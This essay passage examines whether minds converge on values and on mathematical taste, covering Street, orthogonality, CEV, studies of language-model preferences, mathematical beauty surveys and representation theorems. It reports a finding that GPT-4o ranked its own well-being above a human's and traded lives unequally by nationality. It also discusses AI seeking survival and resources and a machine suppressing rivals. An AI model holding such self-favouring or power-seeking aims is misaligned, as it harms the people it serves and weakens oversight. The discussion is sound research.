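Sharon Street, who holds that the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's attitude to it, draws a more sceptical conclusion from evolution. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues against the view, held by Parfit among others, that moral truths are independent of what anyone values. Natural selection has heavily influenced what humans value. If this influence was unrelated to the independent truths, human values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. Reflection would not correct the mismatch, because people test each value against other values with the same history. If selection instead favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, defenders of the view should be able to explain how grasping them helped. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better, namely that parents who cared for their children left more descendants,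 whether or not it was true that they ought to care.

Clarke-Doane replies that if Street's reasoning undermines moral truth, it may undermine mathematical truth too. An ancestor who saw one lion go behind a bush, and then another, was more likely to survive if he expected two. But a fact about lions explains this, and we can state that fact without assuming that numbers exist.

Either way, her argument is a reason to doubt that different species would converge on the same values. Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Bees that reflected would start from that conviction, and would need a reason from elsewhere in their own outlook to reject it.

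### Coherent minds with strange aims

Street also rejects the idea that bad values always contain some hidden contradiction that reflection would expose. In a 2009 paper she discusses ideally coherent eccentrics, imaginary people who hold bizarre values without any mistake of fact or logic. One, invented by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. Another, from Parfit, cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this man plainly irrational. Street answers that he is only very unlike us, if we imagine him in full detail, with his indifference fitting everything else he values.

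It is hard to find a contradiction in Caligula's aims. He can know exactly how his victims feel, since their suffering is what he enjoys. So anyone who thinks he has a reason to stop must say, as Parfit did, that his reasons don't depend on what he cares about. On this view, Caligula could have a reason to stop and never be moved by it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made the same point in 2008 with a story about a species that cares about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. These pebble-sorters have fought wars over which sizes are correct. The correct sizes are the prime numbers, though the pebble-sorters have never stated this rule. They reason about heaps, make discoveries and correct old errors, so their history looks to them like moral progress. They could keep getting smarter forever without coming to care about friendship. LessWrong Wiki's *Alien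 values* uses the same example and adds that the range of possible values is even wider for minds that did not evolve.

Yudkowsky also argued that no argument could persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical process, and for any process that accepts an argument on hearing it, there could be another that does not. This seems right, but it is equally true of arguments in arithmetic. Some possible mind always adds two and two and gets five, and nobody concludes from this that sums have no answers. The argument therefore refutes convergence among all possible minds, but many minds might still agree. Street's eccentrics likewise show that a coherent mind can have monstrous values, without showing how often such minds arise.

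### Does intelligence change what a mind wants?

In a 2012 paper, Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The standard illustration is an immensely intelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips. Bostrom did expect some agreement about means. Nearly any goal is easier to reach if an agent survives and controls resources, so very different minds might all seek survival and resources.

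Readers have interpreted the orthogonality thesis in more than one way. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that intelligence and motivation can be combined in almost any way from the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between them. It objects that people defend the first claim and then use the second to predict hostile machines. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. For example, a tall person can have almost any profession, but we should still expect basketball players to be tall.

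In 2026 a LessWrong essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, started a dispute about how closely intelligence and goals are related. It grants that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality, but argues against expecting a mind that can reflect on and improve itself to keep a crude goal it picked up in training. Because a paperclip is a human-scale concept, the machine must keep working out what counts as one as its understanding of physics changes. It must also protect the goal even after learning that it has the goal by accident. Rivals that value intelligence and freedom of action for their own sake avoid this burden and should win over time, so the essay predicts that minds will tend to pursue more intelligence.

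Critics on the forum replied that even the strong form of orthogonality is about what a skilled designer could build, and that nobody thinks all goals are equally likely to come out of a competition. One pointed to ants, which flourish without being clever, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few sophisticated ones. Another noted that wanting more intelligence leaves almost every other choice open, because there are endless kinds of mathematics to do and endless ways to be a mind. A machine with a crude goal might also win early and suppress all its rivals, which the essay calls the real crux. The essay answers that even a machine without rivals has to repair itself and anticipate surprises, which takes intelligence. That is true, but the machine could value intelligence only as a means to its crude goal, such as making paperclips.

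Selection is different from reflection. If the minds that want paperclips lose and the minds that want intelligence survive, no mind has changed its values. The remaining values would be the ones that helped their owners win, and the essay states explicitly that these need not include any concern for people.

### Would good conditions be enough?

Even people might not converge, though their values start much closer together than those of humans and pebble-sorters. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, asks whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be moved to act on it. It expects little convergence, even assuming that nothing prevents people from producing a very good future if they want one.

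People with different values can agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter can both support a malaria programme. With far greater technology, the first might want to turn lives into undifferentiated bliss, which would contain few preferences to satisfy. People also agree partly because they are pressured to. In 1890, after a campaign by the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a divine revelation and the Church gave up polygamy. Most people have also reflected very little. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

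The first case in the main argument supposes that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants. Careful thinkers may then come to believe them, but the truths may be strange and demanding, and people may decline to act on them or avoid learning them. For example, a man buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that after countless years of reflection he would give the money to strangers instead, but he would probably still buy the present.

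Suppose instead that there are no such truths and that what is good depends on what each person would want after reflecting in the way they endorse. Morality is then closer to what motivates people, but they have less reason to converge on the same values. Forethought describes ethics as having many "free parameters", or settings that nothing fixes. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximize total happiness, and still disagree about which of countless possible experiences are happiest and which physical structures best produce them. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give a simple theory over a strong intuition.

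I don't expect machines to remove these differences, and neither does Forethought. People could use superintelligent advisers to reflect for the equivalent of millions of years, but they would choose different advisers and give them different starting points.

This pessimism depends heavily on an earlier claim by the same group, that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value available. If a roughly decent future were nearly as good as the best one, rough agreement would be enough. Forethought also suggests that trade could substitute for agreement where values don't converge. One group might turn the Milky Way into a pleasant home for people as they are, and a smaller group of utilitarians might take the other galaxies, with each getting nearly everything it wants.

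### Whose wishes come first

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal for what a superintelligent machine should aim at, relies on people's wishes converging at least somewhat under reflection. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more the people they wished to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. If reflection made people's wishes diverge, the machine would have little to act on.

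Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the wishes of living humans. If all minds converged on the same values, the starting point would not matter, and a machine that extrapolated the wishes of one company's chief executive would reach the same result as one that extrapolated everybody's. Few people would accept the executive's machine, because they suspect that the executive's wishes would still favour the executive after reflection. Critics of the proposal likewise suspect that humans' reflected wishes would favour humans. People already cause vast suffering to farmed animals for the pleasure of eating them, and may go on neglecting animals or digital minds after reflection. These critics want the machine to start from every being that can feel.

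Yudkowsky answers that if animals deserve consideration, people who reflected well would want them to have it. This could be right, but one could use the same argument to defend a machine that extrapolates only men's wishes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, worries instead that it would be hard to justify building a machine that cares more about animals than its builders do. Extrapolating an animal's wishes is also puzzling. A chicken that knew more, thought faster and understood moral arguments would hardly be a chicken, and it is unclear why its conclusions should represent the original bird's wishes. It may be better to give weight to the chicken's welfare, which doesn't require the chicken to have views about the future.

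Bostrom extends the question to minds that humans have never met. In a 2024 paper, he uses the term "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe, beings running our world as a simulation, or the gods of religious tradition. Bostrom suggests that humans should be humble towards such a host and build machines that would respect its norms.

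This requires other civilisations to be rational in some sense that humans would recognise, to have stable preferences about regions far from home, and to coordinate well enough to have norms at all. A machine built by humans must then be able to discover those norms. Bostrom allows that members of the host might have conflicting aims, but he mostly assumes that their preferences overlap enough to treat them as a group. Signals between stars take years or millennia, so some of the coordination would have to happen without contact. A civilisation might cooperate because it expects others that think as it does to make the same choice. This works only to the extent that they think alike, so it presupposes some convergence in how minds decide.

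Other civilisations may not form a host that enforces norms. They might hide, care only about their own region, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. If a host does enforce norms, its power gives humans a prudent reason to comply, but that isn't evidence that the norms are good.

### Measuring what language models prefer

Researchers have tried to measure whether language models have consistent preferences and whether different models agree. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because a model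 may favour whichever option comes first.

They then fitted a utility function that allows for wavering. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts the choices, the more the model behaves as if it had one underlying ranking.

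A utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would give 25 per cent. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. More capable models also had more similar utilities, including across model families.

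This looks like convergence, but on values that few people would endorse. Using the same method, Mazeika and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

Later work casts some doubt on both findings. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 statements from the same set and used a model to write six variants of each, three with less of the feature that made it worth choosing and three with more. They had models compare all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, twenty times each. A model that prefers A to B should not become less likely to choose A when A improves. Averaged over 16 model set-ups, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step curves showed no drop in the likelihood of choosing a statement as it improved, although the models ranked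 the versions correctly 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly.

The test is strict, since one small dip fails an otherwise rising curve. But it allows flat curves, so a model that always rejects a statement, however good the variant, still passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on scored highest, at 80.1 per cent, but only 58 per cent of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend.

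Ajayi and colleagues found that performance did not improve steadily with model size. Among three versions of GPT-5.4, the middle-sized one did best. Time to reason helped all three, raising the smallest from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, but GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning than without it. The gains were smallest on religion and personal freedom, subjects on which human writing contains a lot of disagreement. Even where reasoning helps, it makes a model's answers more consistent with each other, and someone with Caligula's values could also be consistent.

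A model's choices also depend on what task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models the questions either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed the same across these settings, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. When asked which of two countries has better vibes or more beautiful people, all five models leaned further towards poorer countries in the video script and towards richer ones when the question came without a task. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a preference measured in one setting is a poor guide to preferences in another. That seems right for the finer trade-offs but too strong for the broad ranking.

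Even perfectly stable agreement between the models would be poor evidence that reflection leads minds to share values, because developers train the models on overlapping collections of human writing. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this overlap is why the models' utilities become more alike. A larger model learns the patterns of approval and disapproval in that writing more accurately, so two large models could come to agree without either having reflected on anything. An independent test would need minds that can reflect on their values and did not learn them from people. Octopuses meet the second condition, but nobody has found a way to prompt them to reconsider their values.

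## Would other minds care about mathematics?

Mathematics looks like the easiest human interest for another mind to share. An alien biologist would study different animals and an alien historian different wars, but 17 is prime on every planet. People who expect aliens to share our mathematics may mean that aliens would reach the same truths, use the same concepts, or find the same results worth having for their own sake. Only the last of these is a claim about what aliens value.

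### What agreement on truths leaves open

The claim about truths is the safest. The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that 317 is prime however our minds are shaped. Two minds that reason correctly from the same consistent axioms can't prove results that contradict each other. They might choose different axioms, though, as Clarke-Doane's examples about infinite sets suggest.

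There are infinitely many mathematical truths, and hardly any of them interest anyone. For example, the equation giving the product of two random hundred-digit numbers is true, but probably nobody has ever written it down or would care about it. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) describes the "British Museum algorithm", a procedure from the 1950s that lists every consequence of some axioms one by one. It would produce true statements for ever, but a mathematician would call almost none of them mathematics. Two civilisations could therefore agree about every statement they had both considered and still have spent their time on quite different ones.

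Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters, who recognise many primes without having the concept of a prime, show that one of the three claims can be true without the others. If a human gave them a textbook of number theory, they might treasure it as a guide to building correct heaps but have no interest in the proofs. Similarly, an alien engineer could know as much calculus as any human and find it useful but uninteresting.

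### Hardy on beauty and seriousness

Hardy gave the best-known account of what mathematicians value in their subject. He thought a result's usefulness had little to do with its worth, and that there was "no permanent place in the world for ugly mathematics". *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) lists the six qualities he looked for: significance, depth, generality, unexpectedness, inevitability and economy.

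Hardy illustrated the last three with Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so none of its prime factors are on the list. So no finite list contains every prime. Adding 1 is surprising, the conclusion is then inescapable, and the argument takes only a few lines.

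Hardy thought a beautiful theorem should also be serious, meaning that it connects significant ideas, ones with links to many other parts of mathematics. He considered a chess problem genuine mathematics but not serious, because nothing outside chess depends on it. He also mentioned that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their reversals (8712 is 4 × 2178, and 9801 is 9 × 1089). He thought this fact was suitable for a puzzle column but of no interest to a mathematician.

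The fact about reversals also depends on writing numbers in base ten, which people presumably do because they have ten fingers. So Hardy's standard excludes some of what is most peculiar to humans. But it may admit something else peculiar to them, because the links a mathematician can see depend on which theories people have already developed. Hardy, who believed that mathematicians discover an existing reality, could reply that the links exist whether or not anyone has noticed them. That seems right about logical links, but every theorem has endless logical links to others, most of them dull, and someone still has to judge which ones make it significant.

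### Beauty that nobody enjoys

If mathematical beauty is part of reality, it might have value even if no mind ever enjoys it. Philosophers have debated whether beauty in general could have this kind of value. Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that beauty and knowledge are good only in relation to conscious beings, and that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate. G. E. Moore replied in 1903 by asking readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever will, one as beautiful as possible, with mountains, sunsets and stars, and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist.

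Many readers share Moore's reaction, but it isn't very good evidence, because picturing the unseen world is already a way of contemplating it. Later in the same book, Moore himself gave unseen beauty very little value compared with the enjoyment of beauty, and by 1912 he thought nothing could be good without some consciousness in it.

His test works even less well for mathematics. It compares a world that contains something beautiful with one that doesn't, but Euclid's theorem is true in both worlds. If theorems had value without anyone thinking of them, every possible world would contain the same amount of that value, and nobody could add to it. People can add only discoveries, proofs and moments of understanding, all of which need minds.

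Sidgwick's and Moore's views imply different answers about what a mind indifferent to mathematics would be missing. Sidgwick thought that only desirable consciousness has final value, so on his view mathematics matters because people enjoy it. An alien that got equal enjoyment from something else would lose nothing by ignoring Euclid. Moore thought that enjoying a beautiful thing is especially good because the thing deserves it, so an alien that understood Euclid's proof and felt nothing would lack something worth having. The belief that aliens *ought* to care about mathematics requires a view like Moore's, but whether they *would* care depends on what their minds are like.

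### Reasons to expect a shared interest

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that aliens would think enough like humans for the two to communicate. He reasoned that all minds have limited time, space and materials, so they should look for ways to solve problems that use little of each. He also thought that very simple ideas are few and very different from one another. As evidence, he described an exploration of the simplest possible computing machines. Most stopped almost at once or repeated themselves forever, but some of the others did something that amounted to counting. No equally simple machine did something that was almost counting but slightly different. Minsky concluded that any mind that searched among simple processes would soon find the same arithmetic as humans.

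This is a good argument for shared concepts in elementary mathematics, but it is weaker for more advanced mathematics because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With eight symbols, there are 64 strings of length two and more than a billion of length ten. Two minds that both started with counting would have many more ways to diverge after a thousand years of research. The argument is also about what minds would discover, which they might value only as a tool.

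Other minds that study nature would also have reasons to study some of the more advanced ideas. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that, for a wide class of physical theories, every continuous symmetry in the laws corresponds to a quantity that never changes. For instance, energy is conserved because the laws are the same tomorrow as today. A civilisation that wanted to understand this would need some mathematics of symmetry, whatever its senses were like.

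Minds that find mathematics useful might also come to love it. In *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, Johnson and Steinerberger (2019) see promise in an evolutionary account on which people enjoy things their ancestors benefited from seeking out. On this account, landscapes with water and shelter are one example, and satisfying explanations may be another, since the pleasure of understanding encourages people to learn more. Any species that survives by learning might need a similar incentive. Intelligent aliens are therefore fairly likely to enjoy finding some patterns for their own sake, though not necessarily the ones mathematicians enjoy. For example, a species whose ancestors survived by predicting tides might be fascinated by oscillations but find primes boring.

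### Reasons to think the interest is human

The mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined an intelligent jellyfish living alone deep in the Pacific. It would feel only motion, temperature and pressure, and Atiyah thought it would find nothing to count because there would be no separate objects around it. Minsky could answer that the jellyfish might count its own pulses, or come across counting while thinking about simple processes. But even if it learned to count, whole numbers might seem as specialised to it as turbulence does to most people.

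In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez similarly argued that people understand mathematics through metaphors based on their bodies, such as thinking of addition as putting piles of objects together and of numbers as places along a path. This could explain why some concepts come naturally to humans. But it doesn't show that the truths depend on human bodies, since a mind could reach the same theorem through another metaphor.

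The case is stronger for beauty. Blåsjö (2018), in *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers in Recent Work on Mathematical Beauty*, defends the view that a beautiful proof is one that suits the human mind, which can follow it naturally. In an ugly proof, the reader can only check each step without seeing where the argument is going. Alan Cain compares such steps to a deus ex machina. Blåsjö finds an early form of the view in Kant, who on one reading thought we enjoy a proof because we notice how well it fits our intellectual powers.

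The proof of the four-colour theorem is a standard example of an ugly proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, too many for a human to hold in mind together. A mind with a much larger working memory might grasp them all at once and find the proof as clear as people find Euclid's. Euclid's proof might be too obvious for that mind to enjoy, as 2 + 2 = 4 is for an adult human.

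Some philosophers locate beauty in the mathematics instead. Ulianov Montano says the function *eˣ* is appealing because it is its own derivative, and he counts staying the same under an operation as a kind of symmetry. Marc Lange holds that a proof explains a symmetrical result only if it uses the symmetry, and that proofs of this kind are beautiful, or at least not ugly. An alien could find these features too. Blåsjö objects that such accounts don't explain why symmetry, rather than some other property, should please anyone, and that they explain ugliness differently from beauty. He also accuses the philosophers of wanting to make beauty respectable, but their motives don't affect whether their theories are true.

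His objection about symmetry is good, but the two views can be combined. A proof may have a real symmetry that makes it easier for a limited mind to grasp, and people may enjoy it for that reason. Every finite mind can grasp only so much at once, so all of them might have reason to like proofs that compress a lot into a little. They would disagree about which proofs compress enough to be exciting, because their limits differ.

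### Do mathematicians agree about beauty?

Researchers can find out how far human tastes in mathematics agree, though they cannot survey aliens. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. They found four groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision, plus a set of mostly unflattering words that few participants thought accurate.

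"Beautiful" had a correlation of 0.75 with "elegant" and 0.57 with "enlightening", but only 0.08 with "simple", where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The low correlation with "simple" is surprising, since mathematicians from Gauss to Atiyah have linked beauty or elegance with simplicity. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that when people try to think of a beautiful proof, simple ones come to mind because they are easier to remember. Blåsjö takes the high correlation with "enlightening" as support for his view that beauty depends on how the human mind works. But the participants rated different proofs, so the study can't show whether two mathematicians would find the same proof beautiful.

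In a later study, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to rate a single proof and found widespread disagreement. The proof came from a published collection inspired by The Book, the mathematician Paul Erdős's imaginary volume of the best proofs. Sa and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of the 112 participants rated it below the midpoint for beauty and 32 per cent rated it above. In a further experiment, *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein tested whether reputation affects these judgements by telling half of 203 mathematicians where the proof came from. This raised the ratings given by pure mathematicians, who are more likely to know about The Book, but not those given by applied mathematicians.

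Sa and colleagues suspected that the low agreement came partly from the rating scales, since two people can agree that one proof is more beautiful than another but disagree about whether either deserves four out of five. They therefore asked 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates to choose the more beautiful equation in each of 20 pairs, drawn from a set of 20 equations. The British mathematicians' scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the Chinese mathematicians' scores and 0.78 with the undergraduates' scores. All three groups ranked Euler's identity, which links *e*, *i* and π, as the most beautiful.

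Shorter equations tended to score higher. For the British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered an equation's score by almost a quarter of the gap between the best and worst scores. This fits the old idea about simplicity better than Inglis and Aberdein's result does, although a short equation can have a very complicated meaning. In a second study, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs. They also agreed fairly well, and Euclid's proof came first.

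Comparing equations in pairs does seem to reveal agreement that rating scales miss. But Euler's identity is famous for being beautiful, and the British and Chinese mathematicians had presumably all met it many times. Sa and colleagues found that equations described with more mathematicians' names didn't score higher, but they concede that this doesn't measure fame. They doubt that Britain and China share a single mathematical culture, but mathematicians in the two countries learn much of the same mathematics and publish in many of the same journals. The result therefore makes it less likely that mathematical taste is a product of national culture, but it provides little evidence about minds with another kind of education.

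Individual taste isn't entirely stable either. In an earlier experiment that Sa and colleagues describe, 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations, then rated them again two to three weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61.

### Taste without training

Mathematical beauty might be little more than a professional custom if it appealed only to people with years of training. So Johnson and Steinerberger tested members of the American public in three online studies, each with about 300 recruits. They excluded between a fifth and a third of the recruits, mostly for failing simple questions about the material.

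The participants read four short arguments. One was the trick, usually credited to Gauss, of adding the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes fifty pairs that each add to 101. Another was the pigeonhole principle, by which some pigeonhole must get at least two letters if there are more letters than pigeonholes. The other two were geometric arguments about sums.

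In the first study, participants rated how similar each argument was to each of four landscape paintings. Their answers weren't random. Each person's ranking of the sixteen pairs correlated positively with the average ranking of everyone else for 156 people and negatively for 77, though the median correlation was only 0.22. In the second study, which used 20-second clips of piano music instead of paintings, the median was 0.09. Averages over hundreds of people were quite consistent, but any two individuals may have agreed very little.

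People might also have matched the arguments and artworks for reasons unrelated to beauty. In a pilot study, some participants paired the pigeonhole argument with a painting of several bears because the argument mentioned a group of friends, so Johnson and Steinerberger replaced the painting. In the third study, new participants rated the paintings and arguments on beauty and nine other qualities based on Hardy's criteria. Ratings of elegance, profundity and clarity best predicted ratings of beauty for both paintings and arguments. Differences in these three ratings between a painting and an argument also partly predicted how similar the first group had found them.

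The third study therefore makes it more likely that the matches were partly aesthetic. It also shows that participants experienced only faint beauty in the arguments, since their average beauty ratings were more than twice as high for the paintings. For arguments, elegance mattered far more than anything else, and people who had not studied higher mathematics relied on it almost entirely.

Training seems to change these tastes. In the music study, the rankings of 28 Yale mathematics students correlated at 0.60 with those of members of the public who had taken advanced courses, but at only 0.13 with those of people who hadn't. Johnson and Steinerberger also tested eight professional mathematicians on the paintings, but that was too few to support firm conclusions. *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?* (Kinnear and Inglis, 2025) found that undergraduates who said they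 understood a proof better tended to rate it as more beautiful. An alien without our schooling would lack this influence, as well as whatever all humans have in common.

### Which problems seem worth solving

Beauty is only one reason to care about a piece of mathematics. Researchers use "interestingness" to mean how much people think a result or problem deserves attention, apart from whether it is true. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared judgements of interestingness from 12 language models with those of two groups of people. The first group was 63 online participants with some college mathematics. They thought about each of ten problems for at least a minute, then rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. The problems came from American school competitions or were variants the researchers wrote by hand. The second group was 48 competitors at the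 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, who judged past Olympiad problems and marked which features make a problem interesting to them.

In the online study, the models' average ratings accounted for 48 to 78 per cent of the variation in the human averages. When the researchers split the participants in half, one half's averages accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted average human interest about as well as other humans did, at least on these 18 problems, two of which were controls.

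The models were much worse at reproducing how people differ. Mishra and colleagues measured how far one set of ratings would have to move, on average, to match another. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points. For individual models, it ranged from 12.4 to 21.9, and only the closest, the small model Mistral 7B, came near the human figure. Combining the answers of several models reduced the distance to about 9.

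The models also seem to judge interest largely by difficulty. Difficulty accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in interest for a typical person, but 90 per cent or more for the models that reason before answering. The models' reasons also had little correlation with the ones people selected. So a model can predict which problems people will like without liking them for the same reasons, and it may not like anything at all. Any agreement with people may come from the human writing that the models learned from, as with language models' other preferences.

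### How much of the taste is shared?

Gangloff studies which theorems mathematicians single out, rather than relying on what people say they like, as surveys do. The main source is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written so that a computer can check every proof. Contributors mark the main results in each file, curators put theorems on lists, and the wider community gives some theorems names.

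Gangloff describes each theorem by features such as the length of its statement, the length of its proof and the number of earlier results it builds on. A theorem's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. A statistical model finds the weights that best predict each group's choices. A joint model finds one set of weights for all three groups, and Gangloff measures how much each group loses if these shared weights replace its own.

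Suppose we take pairs of theorems, one that the curators listed and one that they didn't. With the curators' own weights, the listed theorem gets the higher score in 80 pairs out of 100. Guessing would get 50 right, so these weights gain 30 pairs over chance. If the shared weights get 77 right, they gain 27, and therefore keep 27/30, or 90 per cent, of what the curators' own weights achieve. In general, the share is

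$$s = \frac{A_{\text{shared}} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{A_{\text{own}} - \tfrac{1}{2}},$$

where *A* is the proportion of pairs that the weights put in the right order. The results for Mathlib were:

| Who singled out the theorems | Own weights | Shared weights | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors marking main results | 0.783 | 0.758 | 91% |
| Curators of lists | 0.833 | 0.829 | 99% |
| Community naming theorems | 0.830 | 0.822 | 98% |

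Theorems scored higher if they had long proofs relative to their statements, rested on deep chains of earlier results and drew on several fields. Hardy would have recognised some of this as depth and significance. The same weights seemed to work for algebraists, probabilists and people in other fields. Individual authors had their own stable tastes, but these differences were small compared with what they shared.

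The figures of 91 to 99 per cent measure agreement only about the part of each group's taste that the features can predict, and even the best weights put about one pair in six in the wrong order. The groups' actual choices overlap much less. Of the theorems chosen by at least one of two groups, only 3 to 10 per cent were chosen by both. The features also work poorly for finer choices. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of well-known theorems, such as special cases or weaker versions. Once clues from the surrounding text were removed, the features distinguished the original from its variants only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for guessing. Two minds with the same weights might therefore be drawn to the same areas of mathematics but prize different theorems there.

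The concepts in a theorem are harder still to predict. Later use did not improve predictions of which theorems people single out, but it was the best predictor of which definitions they value. If people value concepts for what they later do with them, a civilisation that did different things could have good reason to prefer different concepts.

Gangloff distinguishes agreement within one culture from objectivity. Mathlib's contributors and curators had similar educations and learned the same famous results, so they may agree because of something in the theorems or because they have learned to value the same things. One can separate these explanations by testing whether people who share less of the culture also agree. Gangloff calls a shared taste more objective the further it extends.

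Two other computer-checked libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, provide such a test. On a list of a hundred famous theorems, Mathlib's shared weights ordered 76.9 per cent of pairs correctly in Metamath, compared with 77.8 per cent for Metamath's own weights. The shared weights also did well in both libraries on theorems named after people. But for results with other names, such as the commutative law, they did worse than guessing in Metamath (41.6 per cent) and little better in HOL Light (53.6 per cent), although each library's own weights predicted these choices well.

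The successful transfer is less impressive because Mathlib's curators also use the list of a hundred theorems. The test shows that the features work in a library with different conventions, but not that a separate community independently chose the same theorems. The failure with other names suggests that what people single out depends partly on why they are doing it. For example, a law like *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* gets a name because people use it constantly, not because its proof is deep.

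Gangloff accepts that no test of this kind can establish objectivity, because everyone tested is a human doing mathematics today. Using language models doesn't solve this problem. Gangloff's model judge did at least as well on papers posted after its release as on earlier ones, so it wasn't just recalling which results the papers had featured. But it had still learned from mathematicians' writing what they admire.

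A machine that learned mathematics without human writing would be a better test. In 2024, Gabriel Poesia and colleagues built a system that starts from axioms alone, proposes its own conjectures and tries to prove them. It looks for conjectures that it can only just prove. But the researchers chose both the axioms and that goal, so the system's preference for such conjectures came from them.

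## When can preferences be written as numbers?

Gangloff gave every theorem a score, and Mazeika and colleagues gave every outcome a utility. In both cases the researchers chose a formula first and then checked how well it matched the choices. Mathematicians and economists have also asked what conditions someone's preferences must meet for such numbers to exist. Their answers are called representation theorems. The conditions are weak if the numbers are only used to rank options, and stricter if they are used to predict choices between gambles or to score a course of action by adding up its steps.

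### Ranking a list of options

A utility function *u* represents a woman's preferences if *u*(*x*) is at least as large as *u*(*y*) exactly when she likes *x* at least as much as *y*. If she has finitely many options, such a function exists as long as her preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two options, she prefers one or finds them exactly equally good. Transitivity means that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.

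*Preference and Utility* (2018), a set of lecture notes from the University of Pittsburgh, builds the function in its proof by counting. Each option's number is how many options on the list are no better than it, including itself. For the hermit crab that ranked a good shell with shocks above no shell, and no shell above a poor shell with shocks, the numbers would be 3, 2 and 1.

If *x* is at least as good as *y*, then by transitivity everything no better than *y* is also no better than *x*, so *x*'s count is at least as high. If *x* is strictly better, its count also includes *x* itself, which *y*'s count does not, so *x* gets a higher number. The two conditions are also necessary. Any two numbers can be compared, and their ordering has no cycles, so nobody whose preferences have gaps or cycles has a utility function.

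The numbers are ordinal, which means only their order matters. The crab's 3, 2 and 1 could just as well be 1,000, 2 and −7. The even spacing of 3, 2 and 1 therefore doesn't mean that the crab's two preferences are equally strong.

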